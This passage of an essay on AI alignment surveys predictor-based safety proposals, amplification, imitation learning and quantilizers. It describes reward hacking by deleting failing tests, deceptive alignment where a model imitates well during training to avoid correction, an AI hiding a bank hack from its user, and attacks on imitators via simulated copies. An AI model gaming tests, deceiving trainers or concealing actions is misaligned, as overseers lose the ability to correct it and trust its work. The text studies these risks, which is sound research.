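Hubinger and colleagues likewise argue that when a model concludes it is predicting itself, almost any output becomes a valid prediction, so it is very hard to guarantee what the model will do. A model can reach this conclusion even if nobody in the story uses AI, because programs generate long texts by feeding the model's words back to it, and a capable model might recognise them as its own. The researchers expect recognising to be easier than writing convincingly, since some things, such as the prime factors of a huge number, are easier to check than to produce.

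They consider two remedies. One is to keep the model from finding out that it wrote the text, which they doubt will work, for the reason just given. The other is to get the model to treat every input as if it had appeared on the internet and predict what would follow. They are unsure whether training would produce this habit. But they consider the basic problem fairly minor, because a model that only predicts itself is useless, so developers will have to fix it anyway.

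Christiano uses self-reference deliberately in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines having a few days to answer a question, Q, with the help of an oracle, J, that instantly answers any other question. If R[Q, J] is the answer he would write down, his considered judgment is a J for which

J(Q) = R[Q, J]

for every Q. The oracle gives the answers he would reach with its help, so further reflection leaves them unchanged. At least one such J exists, provided that it may give its answers at random. To find out who wins from a position in chess, he could ask about the position after each legal move. Each of those answers would depend on others, until the questions reached checkmates that he could judge for himself.

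Like the tenant's equation when a is 1, this one can have bad solutions. Suppose some text, V, made anyone who read it answer V to any question they were working on. An oracle that always answered V would satisfy the definition. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely and hopes that very close scrutiny would catch milder versions. If it couldn't, he would allow only chains of questions that never loop back on themselves. He concedes that a four-year-old with the same oracle would still play terrible chess. He thinks adults have a good chance of doing better, partly because they know to ask how to approach a question.

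To train a predictor to act as J, Christiano would work through 1% of the questions himself and leave the rest to the predictor. If the questions were random files, nearly all would be gibberish, and a predictor could get 99.999% of them right while getting every sensible question wrong. He would therefore have the predictor also guess which questions will come up as he works, and he would take the training questions from those guesses. This would make training resemble use, but each training question would take days of a person's time, and he assumes a very powerful predictor.

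### Text written by other AIs

Assuming that the tenant can't ask this particular model doesn't keep AI out of the prediction, because she could ask another one. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, write an article called "The future of AI", which ended by stating that an AI had written it. They note that OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. When they asked it to name the author at the top of the article, it answered "Sophia".

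Asking for better work makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990, which probably had human players, with one from 2022, which almost certainly had a computer playing. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on the student's case, that AIs write 1% of essays. One human essay in 10,000 deserves a 17, and one AI essay in ten does. Among essays that score 17, the odds that an AI wrote a given one are

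(0.01 × 0.1) : (0.99 × 0.0001), or about 10 to 1.

If a developer asked for the student's 64-hour essay by specifying its quality, the model would mostly predict a chatbot's work. For a school essay, the result would be much the same as using the Assistant, and Biddulph wanted to avoid relying on the Assistant's character.

Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about requests that go far beyond what people can do. If someone asks for a complete solution to making AI safe, dated one year from now, a model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive superintelligence trying to manipulate the reader. This could be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent itself. They compare the model to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should take.

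They consider several remedies, each with a drawback. One is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories or because safety researchers have carried on working after a nuclear war. But a prompt supplies only evidence of the disaster, and a superintelligence could fake that evidence. Suppose the model puts the chance that such a system already exists at one in 1,000, and the chance of the disaster at one in 10,000. If the system would certainly fake the evidence, it is ten times as likely as the disaster to explain the prompt. More extreme scenarios make the problem worse because they are less likely to be real.

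Training only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, reduces the problem but discards recent data. Removing AI-written text instead keeps more data, but the developer has to find nearly all of the AI text, because even a little teaches the model that AI authors are possible. A superintelligence could also get people to write what it wanted.

A developer could also split a long task into short ones and predict them separately, since an AI is less likely to take over a predicted scenario that lasts a week than one that lasts ten years. The pieces can't build on one another, because a year of research that appears overnight would itself suggest that an AI produced it. And if each prediction independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive AI, the developer should expect one in about every 1/p predictions. Asking only for formal proofs that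 a computer can check would make the output safer, but would exclude everyday tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord.

Their last suggestion is to use these methods only for work that people could plausibly do themselves. An amplifier that predicts a few hours of the user's own work already stays within this limit.

### Predictions that affect the user

A prediction can make itself true even with no other AI involved. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts a fall in the stock market, which leads its readers to sell and causes the fall. A model that chose forecasts for their accuracy would have an incentive to push the world towards predictable outcomes. Those outcomes could be bad, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. On a smaller scale, the tenant may read the predicted letter, decide it is good enough, and send it. If the developer then adds her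 letter to the training data, the model will seem to have correctly predicted what she wanted.

The usual remedy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. People could commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and then ask the model about those occasions. Hubinger and colleagues prefer this to supposing that everyone ignores a powerful predictor, because that would be so odd that the model might infer a sinister explanation. But the model could still give weight to the possibility that someone had tampered with the generator, and it would have to account for other AIs trying to predict its output. The researchers conclude that it is probably necessary to describe a world without powerful AI, which brings back the difficulties of the previous remedies. The developer of a letter-writing model can take a more modest step by having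 users complete a random share of their tasks without seeing a draft, and training only on those.

Christiano describes an attack on a system of this kind in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. His system, A, imitates its user, and a person does the work instead in 1% of tasks. A receives a message telling it to run a program, P, which would create N copies of A in its exact current state. Whenever a copy would have consulted a person, another program would answer instead, and its answer to this message would be to run P. The message adds that there is a small chance, ε, that the attack is already under way.

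The real user would discard the message. But A has learned to predict the answer that comes back when it consults the user, and if it is one of the copies, that answer is to run P. Let p be the probability that A runs P. Then the probability that the copies exist is q = ε + p − εp. On one way of counting, there are on average qN copies and one original, so A should run P with probability

p = qN / (qN + 1).

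If ε is one in 1,000 and N is a million, then qN is at least 1,000 and p is more than 99.9%. A second way of counting gives nearly the same result. If A instead ignores the idea of simulations altogether, the attack fails.

Christiano would prefer a system that keeps imitating the human even when it understands that simulated copies may exist. Training might achieve this, but if nobody can see how the system reasons, it might learn a slightly different rule that an attacker could exploit. He also suggests giving the system a computer program that stands in for the user's judgment, so that it need not guess who is answering. That program might take too much computation to run often, and an attacker could still interfere with A's internal workings.

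Another safeguard is a second system that calls in a person whenever there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would consider an action a critical failure. This works as long as the second system gives at least a little weight to the possibility that it isn't in a simulation. But it has to watch constantly and may often interrupt people. Sharing each correction among many copies of A would limit the damage from any one mistake, provided dangerous actions were slow enough for the corrections to arrive in time.

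Christiano thinks the problem is probably solvable and would be surprised if it turned out to be central to controlling AI. He expects weaker systems to show signs of the problem long before it could cause a catastrophe. He doesn't think the problem justifies a large change in research priorities.

### Christiano's change of mind

Christiano had earlier used a counterfactual about a person for a much larger purpose, to define what an AI should value. Philosophers had used similar counterfactuals to define what is good for an individual. Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the most influential accounts that base a person's good on her desires appeal to what she would want if she were idealised in certain ways, such as by being well informed about her options.

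Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition precise enough to give to a machine. The main idea, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, is to model one human brain mathematically, specify an environment for it, and let it spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI would then pursue whatever the modeled person concluded. It would only need to reason about what that conclusion would be, without running the centuries of thought. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

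He later gave two reasons for moving away from this definition. An AI might be capable enough to gain power in the real world but still be unable to reason about something so abstract. The imagined people would also live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He eventually wanted to avoid defining values by any such counterfactual, even a mild one like what people would have said if they had stayed safe.

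He proposed instead using what people actually conclude. The AI would keep them safe, let them deliberate however they liked, preserve their options, and do what they wanted once they had worked it out. This replaces a conclusion that nobody will ever observe with one that people will eventually reach. The drawback is that the AI can now influence the people whose conclusion defines its goal, so if only their final verdict counted, it could do well by manipulating them.

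Christiano's first attempt at preventing this relied on people's ordinary short-term preferences, such as not getting hurt. For each hour, the person judges how much of what she valued has survived in the person she has become, from 0% to 100%. Much later, when she is wise enough to judge the AI's work, she gives it a final score on the same scale. The AI's goal is to maximise the product of all these numbers. If she keeps 99.999% of what she values in each of the 8,760 hours of a year and her final score is 80%, the product is about 73%. If the AI replaces her with an obedient robot during one of those hours, the product is zero, whereas an average of the hourly scores would barely fall. Christiano expects many problems with this way of combining the scores. The approach also works only if whoever supervises each hour understands enough of what the AI knows to notice the tampering.

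A later version also asks about people in possible futures, but keeps them as similar as possible to people who will really exist. They say what they want for their own future, and the AI looks for a course of action that would let it give them what they want. Ideally, none of them could tell that they were only hypothetical. But Christiano points out that someone in one of these futures might grow wiser and realise that the AI had made a mistake early on. If they reported it, the AI would choose a different course and they would never exist, so they might prefer to say that everything was fine.

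## Copying the user and extending the copy

Christiano's definitions of a person's considered judgment go far beyond anything she has done. He also studied a much simpler machine, which he calls a copycat in *Against mimicry*. It predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The counterfactual is mild because it puts the user in the machine's place as she is today, with no extra time, money or wisdom.

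Machines that copy people are common. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and translation systems copy human translators. Copying is appealing for safety because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copy of an ordinary user won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world, because the user wouldn't devise one in its situation. Christiano thinks this would rule out most catastrophes in an unusually simple, robust and easily understood way.

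### The user at the controls

The phrase "what a person would do in the AI's situation" is ambiguous, since a person put in a warehouse robot's place would probably not choose to move boxes. Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the machine by remote control. She pursues her own interests as usual, but acts through the machine's outputs, such as motor commands for a robot or text for a chatbot. She may have information that the machine lacks. If she can see the whole room and the robot has one camera, the robot has to predict her choice from the camera image. If she turns left 70% of the time in situations that look like this one on camera, the best prediction is a 70% chance of turning left.

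Christiano considers two other objections that he thinks he can answer. The first is that the user may be bad at the job, since few people could steer a robot's joints by hand. He would give her an AI system that handles basic movements, let her combine those movements, and train another system to imitate the pair. The second is that predicting how a person would solve a problem seems a roundabout way to solve it. He replies that a predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods as tools. For example, a planning algorithm can help it predict which plan the user will choose.

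### The robot that always fails

The objection he thinks is serious concerns a machine that can't do what the user does. Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as she does.

Let f be the probability that the robot fails, so that it stacks the blocks slowly with probability 1 − f. The human never stacks them slowly. The divergence of the robot from the human is then

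D(robot‖human) = f ln(f / 0.05) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − f) / 0].

If f is less than 1, the last term is infinite, even if the robot succeeds only once in a million trials. If f is 1, the last term disappears and the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 3.0 nats is about 4.3 bits.) So by this measure, the robot copies the person best when it always fails, even though the person nearly always succeeds.

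| Outcome | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fails | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Divergence from the human | 0 | 3.0 nats | infinite |

The robot that always fails also does better on other natural measures. If we measure how often the robot and the human do the same thing, always failing matches the human in 5% of trials and always succeeding in none. If we measure how hard they are to tell apart, a judge who sees a slow success knows it was the robot's, while a judge who sees a failure, and who thought the two equally likely beforehand, can be only about 95% sure.

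Swapping the two policies in the formula doesn't help. Because the robot never stacks the blocks in three seconds, the divergence of the human from the robot is infinite whatever else the robot does. The developer therefore can't use it to choose between robots.

The copycat's promise still holds in a narrow sense, since every failure is something the human might have done, but the robot fails twenty times as often as she does. A coding model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a programmer properly fixes 95% of her bugs and deletes the failing test in the other 5%. If a model can write only clumsy fixes that she would never write, it comes closest to copying her by deleting the test every time.

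A developer could record only whether the blocks end up stacked, not how long it takes. A robot that succeeds slowly in 95% of trials would then match the human perfectly. But this works because the developer has decided that speed doesn't matter. The promise now covers only what the developer chose to record, so a robot that broke a lamp on the way to the blocks would also count as a perfect copy.

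Christiano concludes that if a machine can't match its user, nothing guarantees that it will do only what she would, and that we shouldn't want such a guarantee, because the useful behaviour here is something she never does. The machine's behaviour then depends on how its training approximates a target it can't reach. He thinks the sensible fallback is to give the machine something to maximise, such as the goal that her behaviour seems to serve, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce hers. He would still like to fix direct imitation, because maximising has its own problems.

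A language model has an advantage over the robot because it can produce any sentence its user can type. It may still fail to predict which sentence she would type. If her work depends on a skill the model lacks, the model cannot match her exactly, and the choice of measure matters again.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person make herself easier to copy. He compares imitation with training a system to do whatever its user approves of. Training on approval suits a system too weak to fool its user, while imitation suits one powerful enough to copy her well. He expects real systems to be strong in some ways and weak in others, so they may be able to manipulate a person before they can imitate one.

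His solution is a game with three players: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, another AI system, which acts as the judge. In each round:

1. Hugh carries out the task. He has to succeed, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur makes its own attempt. It has no instructions about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh.
3. Eva looks at the results and guesses which came from whom.

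Hugh might start by stacking the blocks in three seconds, and Eva would learn to check how long the stacking takes. Once Hugh realises this, he slows down to ten seconds. Eva can now identify Arthur only by its failures, because Hugh never fails. To pass for Hugh, Arthur has to stack the blocks slowly, which is what the developer wanted.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule may waste the game chasing stars, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. Christiano would have the human inspect Eva's rule, stop collecting stars and keep scoring as well as he can. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

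Players who respond only to each other's latest move may keep cycling through the same moves. Christiano therefore recommends that Eva learn to distinguish Hugh from all of Arthur's strategies, past and current.

Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which can be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. In general, training fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing a task into one group for Hugh and one for Arthur, where neither can learn any method in the other's group. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem with a clever idea, and a computer proves it by checking ten million cases. Neither can use the other's method, so the computer can't learn the task from this game.

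The game also requires that Eva can tell success from failure and Hugh can understand what Eva is looking for. AI assistants might widen the intersection by helping Hugh act like Arthur. In the video game, he could tell an AI-controlled character which point to move to, so that its path wouldn't look distinctively human.

Playing the game for every decision would take far too much human labour. In normal use, Arthur chooses an action and the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before the action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice. He can question Eva and use other AI assistants, then chooses an action that he would be happy for Arthur to take and that Eva might mistake for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. If the guess is right, Eva scores 1 and Arthur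 scores −1. If it is wrong, the scores are reversed. Arthur always chooses as if this check were about to happen.

Christiano finds this reassuring because Hugh is the only player who chooses actions for their effects in the world. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a catastrophic action would let Eva tell Arthur from Hugh, if she recognised it as catastrophic. These are reasons to expect good behaviour from Arthur, not proof of it, and they depend on keeping Arthur and Eva roughly equal in ability, which is already difficult when people train pairs of AI systems against each other. Since Arthur can do only what Hugh can do, the developer also needs another way to get beyond human ability.

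### Copying a person who has helpers

Christiano's way past that limit is to change whom the machine copies. A person with several AI helpers can often do more than she can alone, so a good copy of the whole group should be more capable than a copy of the person. That copy can then serve as her helper in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to a model, M. Imitative amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M), again and again:

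Mₙ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₙ).

As M improves, so does the person working with it, and M then has a better target to imitate.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method with four processes that run at the same time:

- A person receives a question and asks the model, X, a fixed number of subquestions. She sees each answer before she chooses the next subquestion. She then answers the original question, and the system records every step.
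- Another model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions she would ask and what she would conclude.
- H′ takes her place, works with copies of X and answers many more questions than she would have time for.
- X learns to give those answers directly.

At first, X answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions she could answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that X can answer, and X learns to copy those answers too.

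One of their test problems shows how the difficulty builds up. A table gives the next number after each number: 1 leads to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4 and 4 to 1. The question is where you will be after five steps from 1. The task tree is:

- Where does 1 lead after five steps?
  - Where does 1 lead after two steps? **5**
  - Where does 5 lead after two steps? **7**
  - Where does 7 lead after one step? **4**

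The answer is 4. The coordinator only needs to know that five steps can be split into two, two and one. X can answer the two-step questions once it has learned to copy someone who looked them up in the table. Once X has learned journeys of two or three steps, the coordinator can handle journeys of four to seven, and once X has learned those, eight to fifteen. Five levels cover journeys of up to 63 steps.

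They also sketch a tree for a question with no correct answer to look up, which is how to choose between two designs for a city's public transport:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - Which routes or groups of passengers would it serve badly?
    - How many people would use it?
    - How often would it break down?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What did similar projects cost to build?
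    - What would maintenance cost each year?
  - What could go wrong with each?

The person at the top might learn that one design would carry more passengers and the other would cost less. She then has to decide how much the extra passengers are worth. The model has no outside score for that trade-off, so it has to learn her values from how she combines the answers.

If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Suppose each member works for ten minutes and asks five subquestions, and the tree has four levels below the top. The team then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 members, who do about 130 hours of work in total. This is a way to approximate what the amplifier's user would do with more time, without having to guess how she would spend three weeks working full-time on one question.

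The finished model answers in one go, without the tree, and may have found its own shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because splitting a problem is often inefficient. It also means that we can't tell how the model reasons from how the team reasoned.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, including the table of numbers and finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned all of them, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the problem, but about twice as much computation per question. A short hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The experiments show that training can be stable when the model's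 target depends on the model itself. They don't show that people can split real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

### What splitting a task loses

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, raised a different objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. A skilled translator knows far more than she can explain, and she can use this knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence in context. If you give each word to a different translator, they can't use much of what they know. Dai argues that the same is true of helping someone. To interpret a request well, a person draws on a sense of what the user probably means, what the user would object to and when to check with her, and a helper who sees only a fragment can't apply that sense.

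Developers have a reason to keep the fragments small, since a long message might manipulate the person reading it. Short, common questions leave less room for this. Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities, and described the remaining overseer as someone "only able to respond to the billion most common queries". Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal and to miss ambiguities without noticing. The system might later learn about language and people from outside sources, but Dai thought this would bring back the same choice between consulting people in large chunks, which may corrupt them, and consulting them in small ones, which loses what they know.

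In the discussion that followed, Dai gave the example of an AI that hacks into a bank undetected when its user asks it to make money, because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano replied that this would be an easily avoided failure of competence. He most wants to rule out an AI that hides the hacking because it knows that the user would otherwise stop it. He hopes that a system that reliably leaves its user able to correct it will survive many ordinary mistakes.

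He also thinks that the wording of subquestions matters. A helper asked "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" may ignore everything except speed. He would ask for the pros and cons too, so that whoever devises the plan also looks for harm. This demands a lot of the people who split the tasks, and Christiano wasn't sure that they could do it throughout the tree of subtasks. He agreed that a giant organisation could have bad aims even if all its members had good ones. Another participant suggested that helpers with a lot of information might be competent but unsafe, and helpers with very little might be safe but incompetent. The participant wondered whether an amount in between would work, but nobody settled this. In November 2025, Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* still listed iterated amplification among the alignment ideas whose problems he had tried to explain.

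A tree can also spread persuasive errors. Christiano's imaginary text V, which makes anyone who reads it repeat it, would rise from the bottom of the tree to the top. To a lesser degree, a confident wrong answer is also more likely than a hesitant right one to be passed up at every level. If each of the 781 team members has a one in 1,000 chance of producing something seriously misleading, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. Comparing several answers to the same question would catch some of these errors, but not those that mislead most readers.

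### Experiments with people and models

Ought, a research organisation, tried to find out whether people can solve problems in small pieces. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes an app called Relay, in which people take turns working on a shared problem, each with a strict time limit such as ten minutes. They can pass information to the next person only through the workspace. In other experiments, participants had to split their question into subquestions. People with full background information and unlimited time answered the less informative subquestions, leaving the more interesting ones to participants working under the usual limits.

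*Solving math problems by relay* reports that groups didn't find mathematics problems easy to solve this way. It draws no conclusion about the larger question, because the cause might have been the problems, the teams or the software. The result is weak evidence against splitting, because a few people working for ten minutes each are very different from a team of hundreds, and because Christiano and colleagues expect only that helpers will be better than none.

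EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* tested the idea on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by giving it arithmetic problems with nested brackets, either whole or one step at a time.

| Depth of nesting | Correct in one go | Correct step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, multiplying the model's accuracy by about four at the shallowest and about eleven at the deepest. But the model still got most of the hardest problems wrong, because a single mistake spoils the final answer. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of twenty steps is right only 36% of the time. Newer models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, but their errors still compound over a long enough chain. A single mistake matters less in a transport plan, where one poor estimate of maintenance costs may not change which design is better. But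 a plan is harder to split than the arithmetic problems, which had brackets showing where to split them.

### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation

Amplification assumes that an imitator of people is a safe starting point. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a version of that assumption in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even a highly advanced system that learns to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitator, and an advanced one should be good. Cohen and Hutter think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a catastrophe, and they answer six arguments for expecting one.

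Several of these arguments depend on part of the imitator having its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about. The part that decides has the goal of predicting accurately, which it could best pursue by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's actions have only ever affected the calculation inside the predictor. It can explain all its experience without supposing that its choices affect the outside world, and that explanation is much simpler than one that includes such effects. It may therefore know a great deal about the world without having any reason to think it can affect it.

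Yudkowsky later argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. Suppose part of the imitator works out which keys to press to order parts and build more computers. The imitator needs that plan only to predict what a person would type, and no computers get built unless something presses the keys.

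Another argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that achieving a goal as well as possible is simpler to describe than achieving it as a human would, so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and plan far better than people do. Cohen and Hutter answer that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data. Even the most thorough people, who spend hours on one sentence or years making a computer chip smaller, don't first take over the world to make sure they finish. A predictor that fits all its data would learn this difference. Their answer is strongest for a predictor that has finished training. A network that learns in stages might pick up general planning before it learns how limited human planning is, and it could be dangerous if someone used it at that point.

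**Messages from another universe.** Christiano made the strangest of the six arguments, and he claims only that it might be right. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data. In one of them, intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data, hoping to influence a predictor like this one. They imitate human behaviour accurately until an important moment, then slip in a "mistake" that serves their own ends. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, it will repeat the mistake.

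Cohen and Hutter think the explanation is too complicated to get much weight. The beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds worth influencing, and then find the right people in it. A predictor could make the same selection with no beings involved. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's weight, and the beings add 20 bits, the explanation becomes about a million times less likely. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe someone is broadcasting our own experience to us. Cohen and Christiano have debated this without reaching agreement.

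**Pretending until training ends.** The argument most relevant to current methods comes from a 2019 paper on deceptive alignment by Hubinger and others. Part of a network might have its own goal and understand that training changes the network whenever it imitates people badly. To avoid being changed, that part would imitate people well during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Its training record would look exactly like an honest imitator's.

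In reply, Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe in a future beyond training, since its only use is to improve the current prediction. They also doubt that it could protect itself. The network must contain another part that does the imitating, and during training the schemer only has to let that part run. A component that always let it run would work equally well, so training should gradually turn the schemer's share of the network to something more useful. If the two parts overlap, Cohen and Hutter expect the unused abilities to fade, just as a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music gets worse at music if it is then trained only on pictures.

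They admit that this last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and nobody knows how future ones will be. They also object that the 2019 paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, not imitation. Hubinger maintains that its conclusions apply to any kind of machine learning. An experiment on imitators would be better evidence than either side's argument.

The starting premise is also open to dispute. Nobody has ever had a realistic chance to control all of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what an ordinary person would do with abilities that no person has had. An imitator that ran very fast or in millions of copies might have those abilities. The premise that few people would accept extinction is much safer, but a faithful copy of a person might still do great harm, since people have committed fraud and started wars.

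Christiano's block-stacking robot shows that a machine that can't match a person may behave in ways she rarely or never would. This affects the copycat's promise more than the argument above, because the robot fails by knocking over blocks, and a clumsy imitation of an ordinary person is unlikely to produce a competent plan to conquer the world. The argument is harder to apply to iterated amplification, because its later models imitate a person with hundreds or thousands of helpers, and no record shows what such a group would do if it could take control.

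Today's chatbots aren't pure imitators either, because their post-training includes reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning for long-term goals much more dangerous than imitation and want regulators to treat the two differently. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that reinforcement learning can undo the safety of the original predictor even when the training penalises the model for departing from it.

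## What reinforcement learning does to a predictor of the user

Biddulph argues in *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* that once training maximises reward, the model is hardly "predicting" anything. Developers still use reinforcement learning because it makes models better at their tasks. As a compromise, they usually also penalise the model for moving away from a predictive model. Whether a predictor of the user stays safe under this training depends on how the penalty measures distance and how well the predictor copied the user beforehand.

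### Reward with a penalty for distance

Let π₀ be the predictive model, π the model in training and r(x) the reward for an output x. Training looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where the first term is the average reward of π's outputs, and D is the KL divergence. The number β sets how much extra reward the model must earn to justify a given departure from the predictor. If β is zero, the best policy always produces the output with the highest reward. If β is very large, the model hardly changes.

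*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

r(x) − β[log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total 1. Training therefore multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

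Suppose a predictor expects a programmer to leave a failing test alone 60% of the time, repair the bug 39% of the time and delete the test 1% of the time. The reward is 0 for leaving the test alone, 0.5 for repairing the bug, because repairs often leave another test failing, and 1 for deleting the test.

| | Leaves it | Repairs the bug | Deletes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 60% | 39% | 1% |
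| β = 1 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 2.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 8.8% | 69.5% | 21.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 79.0% |

As β falls to 0.2, repairs become more common, so the training seems to be working. At 0.1, however, the model deletes the test about four times in five. If repairs and deletions earned the same reward, they would keep their original odds of 39 to 1 however small β became. The penalty's main attraction for safety is that no reward could raise the probability of deletion if the predictor had set it to exactly zero.

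Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same objective as a way of updating on evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence to get a posterior probability. Here π₀ is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) plays the part of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Substituting π* into the objective gives

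J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*),

so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from the posterior.

On this reading, the trained model still predicts what the programmer would do, but now given that the result scored well. Biddulph's complaint applies better to training without a penalty. But the quality of the prediction depends on the quality of the score. In the table, a high score is stronger evidence of a deleted test than of a repair, so a perfect Bayesian update leads the model to delete the test.

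### Choosing from the best 1%

Another approach is to limit how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that does this, which she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted person might take by how well it expects them to turn out, then picks at random from the best fraction, q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

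Let T(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off get zero. Actions above it get T(a)/q, since dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets less than that. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost, zero or more, that the ranking ignores. The quantilizer's expected cost is

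Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a)c(a),

which is at most 1/q times the person's own.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose a careful trader has a one-in-a-million chance each day of setting off a market crash that costs £1 billion, so her expected cost is £1,000 a day. A quantilizer that picks from the most promising 1% of her trades has an expected cost of at most £100,000 a day, and at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the crash. The bound is useful for any kind of harm, including one that nobody thought of, as long as the trader rarely causes it. If her chance of causing a crash were 1% a day, the bound would allow a quantilizer to cause one every day.

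Any policy that makes some action more than 100 times as likely as it is for the trader loses this guarantee, because the whole hidden cost might come from that action.

A limit on KL divergence protects less well against rare disasters than the quantilizer does, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, while the quantilizer caps the ratio itself. The quantilizer's divergence from the trader is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy that only had to stay within 4.6 nats of her could cause the one-in-a-million crash about 38% of the time. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* puts both constraints in one family of measures, with KL divergence at one setting and the quantilizer's cap at the extreme.

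The cap makes a quantilizer less useful when the machine can't work as the person does, as with the block-stacking robot. The same essay describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku, but not by human methods. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it almost never produces a solution. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 100.

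Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions on each of two days can make a particular two-day plan 10,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of trusted actions.

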